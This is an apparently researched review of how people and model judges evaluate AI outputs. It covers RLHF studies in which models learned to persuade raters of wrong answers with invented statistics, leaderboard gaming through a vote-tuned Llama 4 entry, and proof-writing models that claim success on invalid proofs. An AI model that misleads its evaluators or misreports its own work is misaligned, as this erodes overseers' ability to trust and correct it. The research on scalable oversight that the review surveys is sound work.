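Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether wrong answers persuade raters, using two tasks with known right answers. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters, small for the time, and had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students by their own account, saw the text and the argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or about 15 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers counted a program as correct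 if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, an average of 34.

The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. This imitated their raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. This reward's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters.

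| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

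Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the higher acceptance rates don't come from a different set of questions. Raters also didn't put in less effort. They used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540).

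The raters' comments help explain the change. Before training, the model sometimes invented nonsensical evidence, or started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was plausible. One rater accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", although the model had made up the statistics. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, so raters depended more on their own tests. One such program passed all four of a rater's tests and convinced the rater completely, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

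Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models were right more often, and the rate at which raters accepted wrong outputs rose much less. This supports the view that the imperfect reward, rather than RLHF itself, had made the errors more convincing.

### A partial replication that failed

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for the reading task. The code cut off each text after a few hundred tokens before the model saw it. GPT-4o, used as a judge, found that the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer for 86–88% of the questions, so the model usually could not gain approval by working out the answer from the text. The reward model did not see the text at all. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training with Chatbot Arena rewards,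 the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave both the model and the reward model the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text alone therefore did not explain the original fall in accuracy, though it made a large difference to what the model could learn.

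A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that training software commonly cuts texts short, and that a reward model without the text represents a person who has no time to check it. The second point is reasonable, since their own raters could have read only about a fifth of each text. But it doesn't explain why the model answering the question also lacked the text. The original paper also described its training as standard practice without mentioning either restriction.

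The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, so the finding that raters accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models still stands. It is much less clear how often ordinary RLHF produces such models. The criticism affects the programming result less. Although the study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result. However, the code also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to follow.

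### Tone and first impressions

Raters can also be too trusting when the model hasn't been trained on their approval. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously. They then asked crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, to rate the texts and mark factual errors. Because the instructions might also change how many errors the models made, the researchers carefully marked the errors in 300 of the outputs themselves.

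Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive texts. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, but crowdworkers reported more in the cautious ones. Assertiveness also correlated with raters' overall quality scores (0.68), although this alone does not show that tone affects the scores, since good answers might sound more confident. The result for factual errors is stronger evidence that tone affects raters' judgments, and it agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that confident wording makes readers less likely to report an error.

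Asking raters about each kind of error separately doesn't fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression had apparently affected their judgement of the facts.

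In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Wu and Aji also found that scoring accuracy separately from other qualities significantly improved the evaluations by language models but not those by crowdworkers.

### Voting on chatbots

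On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor enters any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site calculates a strength for each model from these votes, using the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two models. If *a* and *b* are equal, each model has a 50% chance of winning, and if *a* is greater by 1, A wins 73% of the time. The strengths summarise voters' preferences, so anything that wins votes raises them, including a correct answer or an attractive layout.

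Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the two by adding style to the formula. For length, they replaced *a* − *b* with *a* − *b* + *g* × *z*, where *g* measures how much voters favour longer answers and

*z* = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (sum of the two lengths)

An extra 20 tokens gives a *z* of 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. The researchers also included headings, bold text and lists, but length had the largest effect. With these adjustments, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

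Arena later added emojis and tone to the analysis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Both analyses are observational. If longer answers are more useful, perhaps because they explain the reasoning, adjusting for style will also remove some real differences in quality.

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Arena's leaderboard. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users noticed the public version lacked the ranked version's expressive, emoji-filled style. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Arena that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The customised version dropped in rank in Arena's analysis of tone and emojis.

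*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose which scores to publish. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena replied that its testing policy was public and open to every developer. It also estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes would raise a score by only about 11 points, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in.

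Arena's estimate concerns gains from luck, which new votes will correct. But a version that did well because voters like emojis will keep its advantage, since the new voters probably like them too. Testing many versions can therefore select for persuasive style in the same way as RLHF, even if the statistics are sound.

Singh and colleagues also trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a model judge rather than human voters. The experiment shows that a developer can train a model to suit an evaluator's preferences, but it does not measure how much this would improve the model's results with Arena's human voters.

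A separate criticism is that the leading models are too close to rank reliably. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* gives this as two votes. On MT-bench, which uses experts and carefully chosen prompts, changing the top model required removing 83 of 2,575 judgements, according to MIT's *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*. The researchers chose the votes that most affected the ranking, so removing two at random would almost never change the leader. Their result is a good reason to ignore tiny leads at the top, but it doesn't show that voters prefer wrong answers.

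Surge AI claims that wrong answers often persuade raters. It reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells the work of paid raters, so it benefits if people distrust volunteer voting, and some of the disagreements may be about taste. But some of the votes it cites are clear mistakes. In one, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, although the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

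### Raters who consult a chatbot

Raters may also use a model to make the judgement without telling the researchers. Wen and colleagues hired 20 programmers and kept only 10 after a training phase. They dropped some for cheating, such as submitting evaluations that looked like ChatGPT's writing, and others for carelessness, but did not report how many of each. They also disabled copying in the rating software so raters could not paste the program into a chatbot.

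This shows that the problem occurs even in a small, closely supervised group, but not how common it is among crowdworkers. Double grading may not detect it, because two raters who ask the same chatbot will tend to agree even when the chatbot is wrong. Kappa could therefore rise as the number of independent human judgements falls.

### Critiques that find flaws and invent them

Researchers have also openly given raters help from AI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a model wrote critiques to help people find flaws in answers. With this help, people reported more flaws of every kind and rated the answers lower. They based most of their critiques on the model's suggestions and edited only 15.3% of the suggestions they used. They took slightly longer, mainly because they wrote more critiques.

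People reported more minor, major and critical flaws, with the largest increase in minor ones. More criticism does not necessarily mean more accurate judgement. The low rate of editing may mean that the suggestions were good, or that people accepted them without much checking.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, dealt with part of this problem by planting errors. At OpenAI, they trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on code written by ChatGPT. The training had three main steps:

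1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. They were supposed to keep only bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.
2. They compared several critiques of the altered code and rated them for completeness, invented bugs, trivial complaints and overall helpfulness.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT.

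This method also uses RLHF, so it could in principle have produced critiques that only sound expert. The inserted bugs reduced this risk because contractors knew of at least one real error that a good critique should mention.

CriticGPT found far more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews and also to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

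CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + *L* × number of passages criticised

where a larger *L* favours longer critiques. They did not know which balance would be best for raters.

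Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them produced critiques about as complete as the model's own. These critiques contained fewer invented bugs than the model's, but more than those of contractors working alone. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added them, so they mostly filtered the model's output.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem and a person reviewed the answer with the critique, the person lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second person rated answers called "flawless" without a critique, they did so in 6% of cases. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Reviewers who saw the critique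 might also have lowered some ratings for flaws that were not real. The difference is evidence that "flawless" answers often contain overlooked errors, but it does not measure how much more accurate the reviewers became.

### Help that makes raters worse

To measure accuracy, researchers need to know which judgements are right and what raters would have decided without help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that measured both. The task was to decide whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and the researchers had reliable labels for 1,918 of them. Their AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

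The checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the crowdworkers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the checker's output for the difficult sentences. The percentages show how often individual raters were right:

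| What raters saw | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than without assistance |
| Two opposing arguments, each with its own verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

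Raters who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts gained the most when it was right, but did worse than they would have alone when it was wrong. This over-reliance offset enough of the benefit that their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that a rater who gets a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Telling raters how confident the checker was did not prevent over-reliance, and neither did repeated warnings that the output could be misleading.

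Quotations improved accuracy when the checker was right and did not reduce it when the checker was wrong. They may have helped even in the second case, because a wrong verdict can come from misreading good evidence. Using quotations with more raters per sentence, while the checker still handled the rest, brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of the gain over 89.3% may have come from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

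Practice also changed how help affected accuracy. In a later round, crowdworkers working alone judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now made raters significantly less accurate overall.

### When assistance has helped

Assistance has worked best when it gave raters information they lacked but could check themselves. OpenAI's contractors did not always know the relevant software library, but they could run the code to test a comment about it. DeepMind's crowdworkers benefited from quotations while they were inexperienced, and they could read each one before deciding. In the reading task, by contrast, Wen and colleagues' raters had little time to check the model's argument against a long text.

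A critique is harder to use safely than a quotation because it directs the rater to a particular passage and also includes a judgement that something there is wrong. One possible safeguard is to have raters record their own judgement before they see the model's. Jain and colleagues cite research in which this reduced over-reliance, though they did not test it themselves.

It also helps if people are better than the model at the items they judge. Jain and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that teams of people and AI are then more likely to beat both people alone and AI alone. The DeepMind researchers created that situation, even though the checker was better overall, by sending people only the sentences the checker was unsure about. But this means nobody reviews the checker's confident mistakes. From the published accuracy figures, the checker must have been wrong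 about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it handled alone. The majority vote of the raters with quotations was wrong for about 43 of their 280 sentences, so about three quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences that no rater saw.

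## Grading 5,000 competition proofs

The raters in DeepMind's experiment judged one sentence at a time and could look up the facts. A proof is harder to judge because one wrong line can invalidate several pages, and looking up the result doesn't help, since the statement is usually true even when the proof is wrong. Competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and its American counterpart, the USAMO, therefore rely on people to mark proofs, and researchers have borrowed their methods to grade language models.

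*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of USAMO 2025. Each model attempted each problem four times, and two judges marked every solution out of 7. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 out of 42 points, and seven of the 11 averaged 2 or less. Leading models at the time already matched top human contestants in competitions that check only a final number.

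The failures were easy to miss in the text. People who cannot solve a problem usually know it, but the models almost always claimed to have succeeded. They called crucial steps trivial or claimed a general rule after checking a few small cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the judges could not find.

Language models could not replace the human judges, even when given a marking scheme and a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, while the human judges gave them 0.9. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, came closer to the human scores overall but gave o1-pro 12.8 points, compared with 1.2 from the human judges.

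Six problems exposed the weakness but were too few to rank similar models. Several of the same researchers then organised grading on a much larger scale.

### One proof through the procedure

For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs of 1,010 competition problems in four weeks. All the judges had competed at the IMO or reached the final stage of selection for it. Including second readings, each judge graded about 430 proofs on average, or 15 a day. The researchers chose problems that models would solve about half the time, and the judges accepted 43% of the proofs.

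One of the rejected proofs, by DeepSeek-R1, is about three positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c* whose product is 1. The model tries to show that a certain expression *Q* is at least 2:

*Q* = (*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *b* + 1) + (*b* + *c*)/(*b* + *c* + 1) + (*c* + *a*)/(*c* + *a* + 1)

The proof correctly shows that *Q* ≥ 3 − *S*/3, where *S* is the sum of the three cube roots, and that *S* ≥ 3. It then concludes that *Q* ≥ 3 − 1 = 2. But a larger *S* makes 3 − *S*/3 smaller. For the numbers 8, 1 and 1/8, *S* is 3.5, and the argument guarantees only that *Q* is at least 1.83. The claim is true, so a judge has to notice that the last inequality doesn't follow.

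The grading procedure for such a proof had five steps:

1. The judge opened the proof in a web interface, which showed the problem and an official solution, if there was one, but not the name of the model.
2. For most of the project, the judge also saw a list of possible flaws written by o4-mini.
3. The judge marked the proof correct or incorrect, wrote a short reason, and could highlight the sentence at fault.
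4. A judge who was unsure could flag the verdict as uncertain, which happened for less than 3% of proofs. Judges could also abstain if they lacked the expertise or found the proof too convoluted.
5. A second judge graded about one proof in ten. If the two disagreed, a coordinator, who was an experienced judge and one of the researchers, looked for the reason.

The coordinator would have seen a disagreement if only one judge had noticed the faulty inequality, but nobody would have rechecked the proof if both had missed it.

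### How much a correct proof may leave out

Marks out of 7 give more information than a verdict of correct or incorrect, but they require a marking scheme for every problem, and experts still disagree. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts marked 48 USAMO solutions with planted errors. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

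A binary verdict hides most one-point differences, but it makes those at the boundary more serious. If one judge tolerates a small gap and the other does not, they disagree completely. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore told judges to accept any proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7, and worked out with them what this meant in practice:

| Acceptable in a correct proof | Enough to fail it |
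|---|---|
| A small calculation mistake that is easy to fix | Leaving out long algebra, even if the proof describes the method |
| A missed special case that is easy to settle | Generalising from a pattern without proving it |
| A skipped step that needs little reasoning | Calling a step trivial when the reason is not immediately obvious |
| Using a well-known theorem, such as one with a Wikipedia article | Citing a theorem that does not exist or is hard to find |

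The models had been told not to skip steps, so judges had to assume that a model could not prove any step it wrongly called trivial. A teacher might treat a strong student less harshly.

The rules still require judgement. If the one wrong inequality sign in DeepSeek-R1's proof is corrected, the argument no longer shows that *Q* is at least 2, and the model would need a different proof. A grader could mistake this error for a small slip because it affects only a single sign.

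Other researchers have used different pass marks when converting marks into verdicts. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, required 6 points. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, required all 7. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) lowered the pass mark from 7 to 6, which changed the measured accuracy of most model judges even though the proofs and their marks stayed the same.

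### From 90.4% agreement to a 5% error rate

The two judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they both graded. If they accepted 43% of those proofs, the same share as in the whole collection, chance agreement was about 0.51 and Cohen's kappa was about 0.80. Kappa was much lower, at 0.34, for DeepMind's raters, who graded arithmetic solutions with correct answers and rejected few of them.

Dekoninck and colleagues also used the agreement to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. Suppose each judge makes a mistake with probability *p*, independently of the other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

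0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

This simplifies to 2*p*² − 2*p* + 0.096 = 0, which gives *p* = (1 − √0.808)/2, or about 5%. The other solution, 95%, would mean the judges were nearly always wrong. The 90.4% has a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points, so even if the assumption of independence holds, *p* could be from about 3.6% to 6.5%.

The coordinator found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. This suggests that most wrong verdicts come from judges accepting faulty proofs. If all of them do, the 5% of verdicts that are wrong are all among the 43% of proofs marked correct, and about 12% of the proofs marked correct are faulty. A developer who trains a model on those proofs would then be using noisier data than the 5% error rate suggests.

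### When both judges miss the same error

The independence assumption is doubtful because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that 192 of every 1,000 proofs contain a subtle error that each judge has a 50% chance of noticing, and that the judges grade the other 808 perfectly. Both judges notice the error in 48 proofs, both miss it in 48, and they disagree on 96. They agree on 90.4% of all the proofs, as in the real data, but each judge is wrong on 9.6% of them, nearly twice the published estimate.

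It is possible to calculate the error rate without assuming independence, but only if we know how often both judges are wrong. When they disagree about a binary verdict, exactly one of them is wrong. The average error rate is therefore half the disagreement rate, or 4.8%, plus the share of proofs that both get wrong:

| Proofs that both judges get wrong, per 1,000 | Average error rate of a judge |
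|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% |
| 3 (expected if mistakes are independent) | 5.1% |
| 20 | 6.8% |
| 50 | 9.8% |

The agreement figure shows that the error rate is at least about 5%, apart from sampling error, but gives no useful upper limit. To find one, the researchers would have had to recheck a sample of the proofs the judges agreed on, especially those both accepted. The coordinator instead reviewed the disagreements, which cannot include a shared mistake.

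Huang, Tang and colleagues did something similar with another collection, IMO-GradingBench. They had models look for errors in proofs that human graders had given full marks, then reviewed a sample of the rejections by hand. In eight of the ten Gemini 3 Pro rejections they reviewed, the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed. GPT-5 had done so in nine of 20, and had pointed out minor flaws in another nine. A much smaller Qwen model found one critical error in 20 rejections, and 18 of its objections were nonsense.

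These results show that human graders sometimes accept seriously flawed olympiad proofs, but not how often, because the researchers reviewed only proofs that a model had rejected. The results also do not show whether a second human grader would have missed the same errors.

### A list of suspected flaws beside each proof

The judges had graded several hundred proofs before Dekoninck and colleagues added the issue summaries. For each new proof, o4-mini described the argument in a few sentences and listed up to four possible problems, most serious first. It was not allowed to give a verdict. It had to report anything doubtful, including every step described as trivial in the proof, so the judges could expect many false alarms. They said the summaries helped them work faster and find errors more accurately.

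Experiments on critiques have shown that such help can also mislead raters. To check for this, the researchers had o4-mini grade proofs and compared how often its verdicts matched the judges' before and after the summaries were introduced. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had not biased the judges.

The check would probably have revealed judges who simply copied the model's opinion, but it could have missed a smaller effect. If 400 proofs came before the change and o4-mini agreed with the judges on about 84% of them, an increase in agreement of less than about four percentage points would not have been statistically significant. The mix of problems and models also changed during the project, which could have hidden a real effect or produced a false one.

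Agreement with o4-mini is also an ambiguous measure of bias, because it should rise whether the summaries help judges notice real errors that o4-mini can also recognise or lead them to accept false objections. The lack of a clear change is therefore a little surprising, given how useful the judges found the summaries.

The check provides even less evidence about errors missing from the list. A judge who has examined four suspicious passages may read the rest of the proof less carefully. Two judges who see the same list may then overlook the same error, which would make the 5% estimate too low.

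This could matter most for o4-mini's own proofs, which made up about a fifth of the collection outside one experiment. When the researchers tested four models as judges of one another's proofs, o4-mini did worst on the proofs it had written itself, though the differences were small. In the excluded experiment, o4-mini chose the best of several proofs it had written. The researchers hid the summaries there so that the same model would not influence both the choice and the grade. Showing summaries for a random half of all proofs would have been a better test of bias, especially if two judges had graded some proofs from each half.

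### Right answers without valid proofs

Some problems in the collection have a final answer, so the researchers could measure how much final-answer checking overstates a model's ability. They kept only solutions with the right answer and had judges decide whether the accompanying proof was valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar final-answer scores, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its score and o3 lost almost 30%.

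Judging errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference, since the judges did not know which model had written each proof. The losses may be underestimates if judges miss real flaws more often than they see flaws that aren't there. But some of the invalid proofs may be incomplete rather than wrong.

The models rarely warned the reader, even though their instructions asked them to say when they were unsure of a step. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem. All but five of these came from o3, which also lost the most points for invalid proofs.

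### GPT-5 at the human level

Dekoninck and colleagues also tested models as judges on 292 of the proofs. GPT-5's verdict matched the human one 89.3% of the time with one attempt and 90.8% with a majority vote over five attempts. They describe this as on par with human performance, which they put at 90.4%.

The 90.4% is how often two human judges agreed, which doesn't show how often they were right. The comparison is still fair because GPT-5's score also measures agreement with human verdicts. GPT-5 agreed with a judge about as often as another judge would. If 5% of the human verdicts are wrong, a perfect judge would score only about 95%, and a model could get closer to 100% only by repeating people's mistakes. Mahdavi and colleagues consider the labels too noisy for testing the strongest model judges.

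A model can also score fairly well without understanding the proofs. A small classifier trained on numerical summaries of the text reached 75.3%, more than Claude Sonnet 4's 70.6%. An even simpler rule accepted a proof only if it contained a row of three hyphens and its problem didn't contain the word "triangle". It scored 65.1%, because models were bad at geometry and the stronger OpenAI models often separated sections with hyphens. But rejecting every proof would score about 64%, since only 36% of the test proofs were correct. GPT-5 scored far higher than either shortcut.

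### Competition proofs in late 2026

Models have improved at writing proofs much faster than the early results suggested. In July 2025, four months after *Proof or Bluff?* first appeared, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that IMO graders had awarded its Gemini system 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal score. At the 2026 IMO, a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored all 42, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (ABC Color, 2026) also reports a perfect score for a Huawei system. Olympiad problems can therefore no longer be used to rank the best systems.

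Model judges are good at estimating how well a system does overall. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the average marks that an automatic grader gave to 14 models correlated at 0.96 with experts' marks on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) also reports that automatic marks were highly consistent with those of experts who graded blind. But errors in marking individual proofs can cancel out in an average, and *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* recommends human verification when the mark on an individual proof matters.

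Language models still struggle to grade proofs with subtle errors. Ospanov and colleagues had 20 models grade solutions containing planted errors, and measured agreement using a form of kappa that penalises large differences in marks more than small ones. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76, higher than any model's agreement with the experts.

People now often read a proof after a model has graded it. For USAMO 2026, the MathArena platform first had a jury of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade the solutions. Its team then reviewed every solution by hand, with the jury's explanations available to save time. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that small problems in the rubrics' wording often misled the model judges and were a major source of disagreement with the human marks. Unlike the Open Proof Corpus judges, who never saw a model's verdict, these reviewers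 could read the jury's explanations, so their agreement with the jury is weaker evidence that either was right.

Using several models does not eliminate shared mistakes. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a Nemotron system that earned 30 points from the official graders at the 2026 IMO, one above the gold-medal cutoff. The system checked its proofs with a model while it worked, and a separate jury of models graded them afterwards. The checker and the jury usually agreed, but they also made the same error, which the paper attributes to a "shared blind spot" in model-based checking. The system found a proof of problem 6 after the deadline. Independent mathematicians later gave it 4 points out of 7, so it would fail under the rules of the Open Proof Corpus.

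## Checking model judges against mathematicians

Model judges can share a blind spot, as the Nemotron system's did, so researchers need to know how a judge's marks differ from mathematicians' marks before they rely on it. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured this for university mathematics.

The researchers took 272 problems from textbooks and graduate exams in ten subjects, including probability, algorithms and graph theory, and reworded them to make memorised solutions less useful. Five models attempted every problem, giving 1,360 proofs. Forty-eight experts graded the proofs, as did seven models. Every expert had at least taken doctoral courses and was matched to problems in fields where they published.

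The experts worked for more than 1,000 hours, or at least 44 minutes per proof:

1,000 × 60 / (272 × 5) = 44

If two experts read every proof, each reading took about 22 minutes. At that rate, fifteen readings would take five and a half hours, which is consistent with the daily output of the Open Proof Corpus judges.

### Six scores and two rubrics

Experts and models chose from the same six scores, and a proof passed if it received at least 0.9.

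| Score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complete and correct |
| 0.9 | One small oversight, such as a missing edge case or an unexplained fact |
| 0.75 | One small error that does not spread to the rest of the proof |
| 0.5 | Several small errors, or a medium-sized one that affects later parts |
| 0.25 | Small errors throughout, or a large early one that invalidates the rest |
| 0 | No proof, a completely wrong one, or a proof of something else |

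The pass mark separates proofs that leave something out from proofs that get something wrong, and graders can find these hard to tell apart. One problem concerns a network of *n* points in which any group of exactly *n*/2 points has at least *n*/2 + α*n* neighbours, where α is a positive constant. The solver gets a sequence of sets, each missing at most α*n* points, and must show that some route visits the sets in order.

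The standard proof tracks the points a route could have reached so far. If there are at least *n*/2 of them, they have at least *n*/2 + α*n* neighbours. At most α*n* of these neighbours lie outside the next set, so at least *n*/2 points remain reachable. But the assumption covers only groups of exactly *n*/2 points, so if more are reachable, the writer must first pick *n*/2 of them. The rubric gives 0.9 to a proof that skips this step but "clearly intends" it, and 0.75 if the writer seems to believe that the assumption covers larger groups. The grader's guess about what the writer meant can therefore decide whether the proof passes.

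Each problem had two rubrics. The expert rubric allows standard graduate theorems and lets the writer skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course-specific rubric penalises advanced results that the writer does not derive. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted both, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, and experts revised them. The experts graded with the expert rubric only, while the model judges used each in turn.

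Another published problem shows why the rubrics needed people's attention. It concerns descents, the places in an ordering of the numbers 1 to *n* where a number is followed by a smaller one. The solver must prove that the number of alternating orderings, which go up and down in turn, equals the number of orderings with no descents, minus the number with one, plus the number with two, and so on. The claim is false as stated, because for *n* = 2 the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, but the ordering 1, 2 is alternating. Under the rubric, solvers earn marks for proving a corrected version and lose marks for asserting the formula for every *n*.

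Two experts graded each problem independently where possible, and a third settled disagreements. As in the Open Proof Corpus, this procedure could not catch errors that both graders missed.

### How the judges compared

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues published enough detail about three of the judges to work out how often each agreed with them:

| Judge | Proofs passed | Passed, of those experts failed | Failed, of those experts passed | Agreement with experts | Kappa |
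|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 82% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 79% | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 74% | 0.28 |

The last two columns, and the 9% and 2%, are calculated from the published rates. Llama 4 Maverick accepted three quarters of the proofs that experts rejected. Its 74% agreement with the experts is not far above the 67.7% that a judge would reach by accepting every proof.

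DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', mainly because its errors partly cancelled out. Out of every 100 proofs, it passed about 13 that the experts failed and failed about 8 that they passed.

GPT-5.2 Pro did best overall. It gave an average score of 0.830, compared with the experts' 0.795, and its scores had the highest correlation with theirs (0.69). It may have had an advantage because it drafted the rubrics. Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges barely favoured proofs by models of their own family, but this does not show whether a judge applies a rubric it wrote better than other judges do.

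In single subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 inflated average scores by up to 0.18, DeepSeek-V3 by up to 0.20, Qwen 2.5 Max by up to 0.30 and Llama 4 Maverick by up to 0.36. Across all subjects, Llama inflated them by 0.106 and Qwen by 0.083. The two largest biases were in combinatorics, where the published pass rates are all multiples of one eleventh. This suggests that the subject has only a few dozen proofs, so the exact size of the bias there is uncertain.

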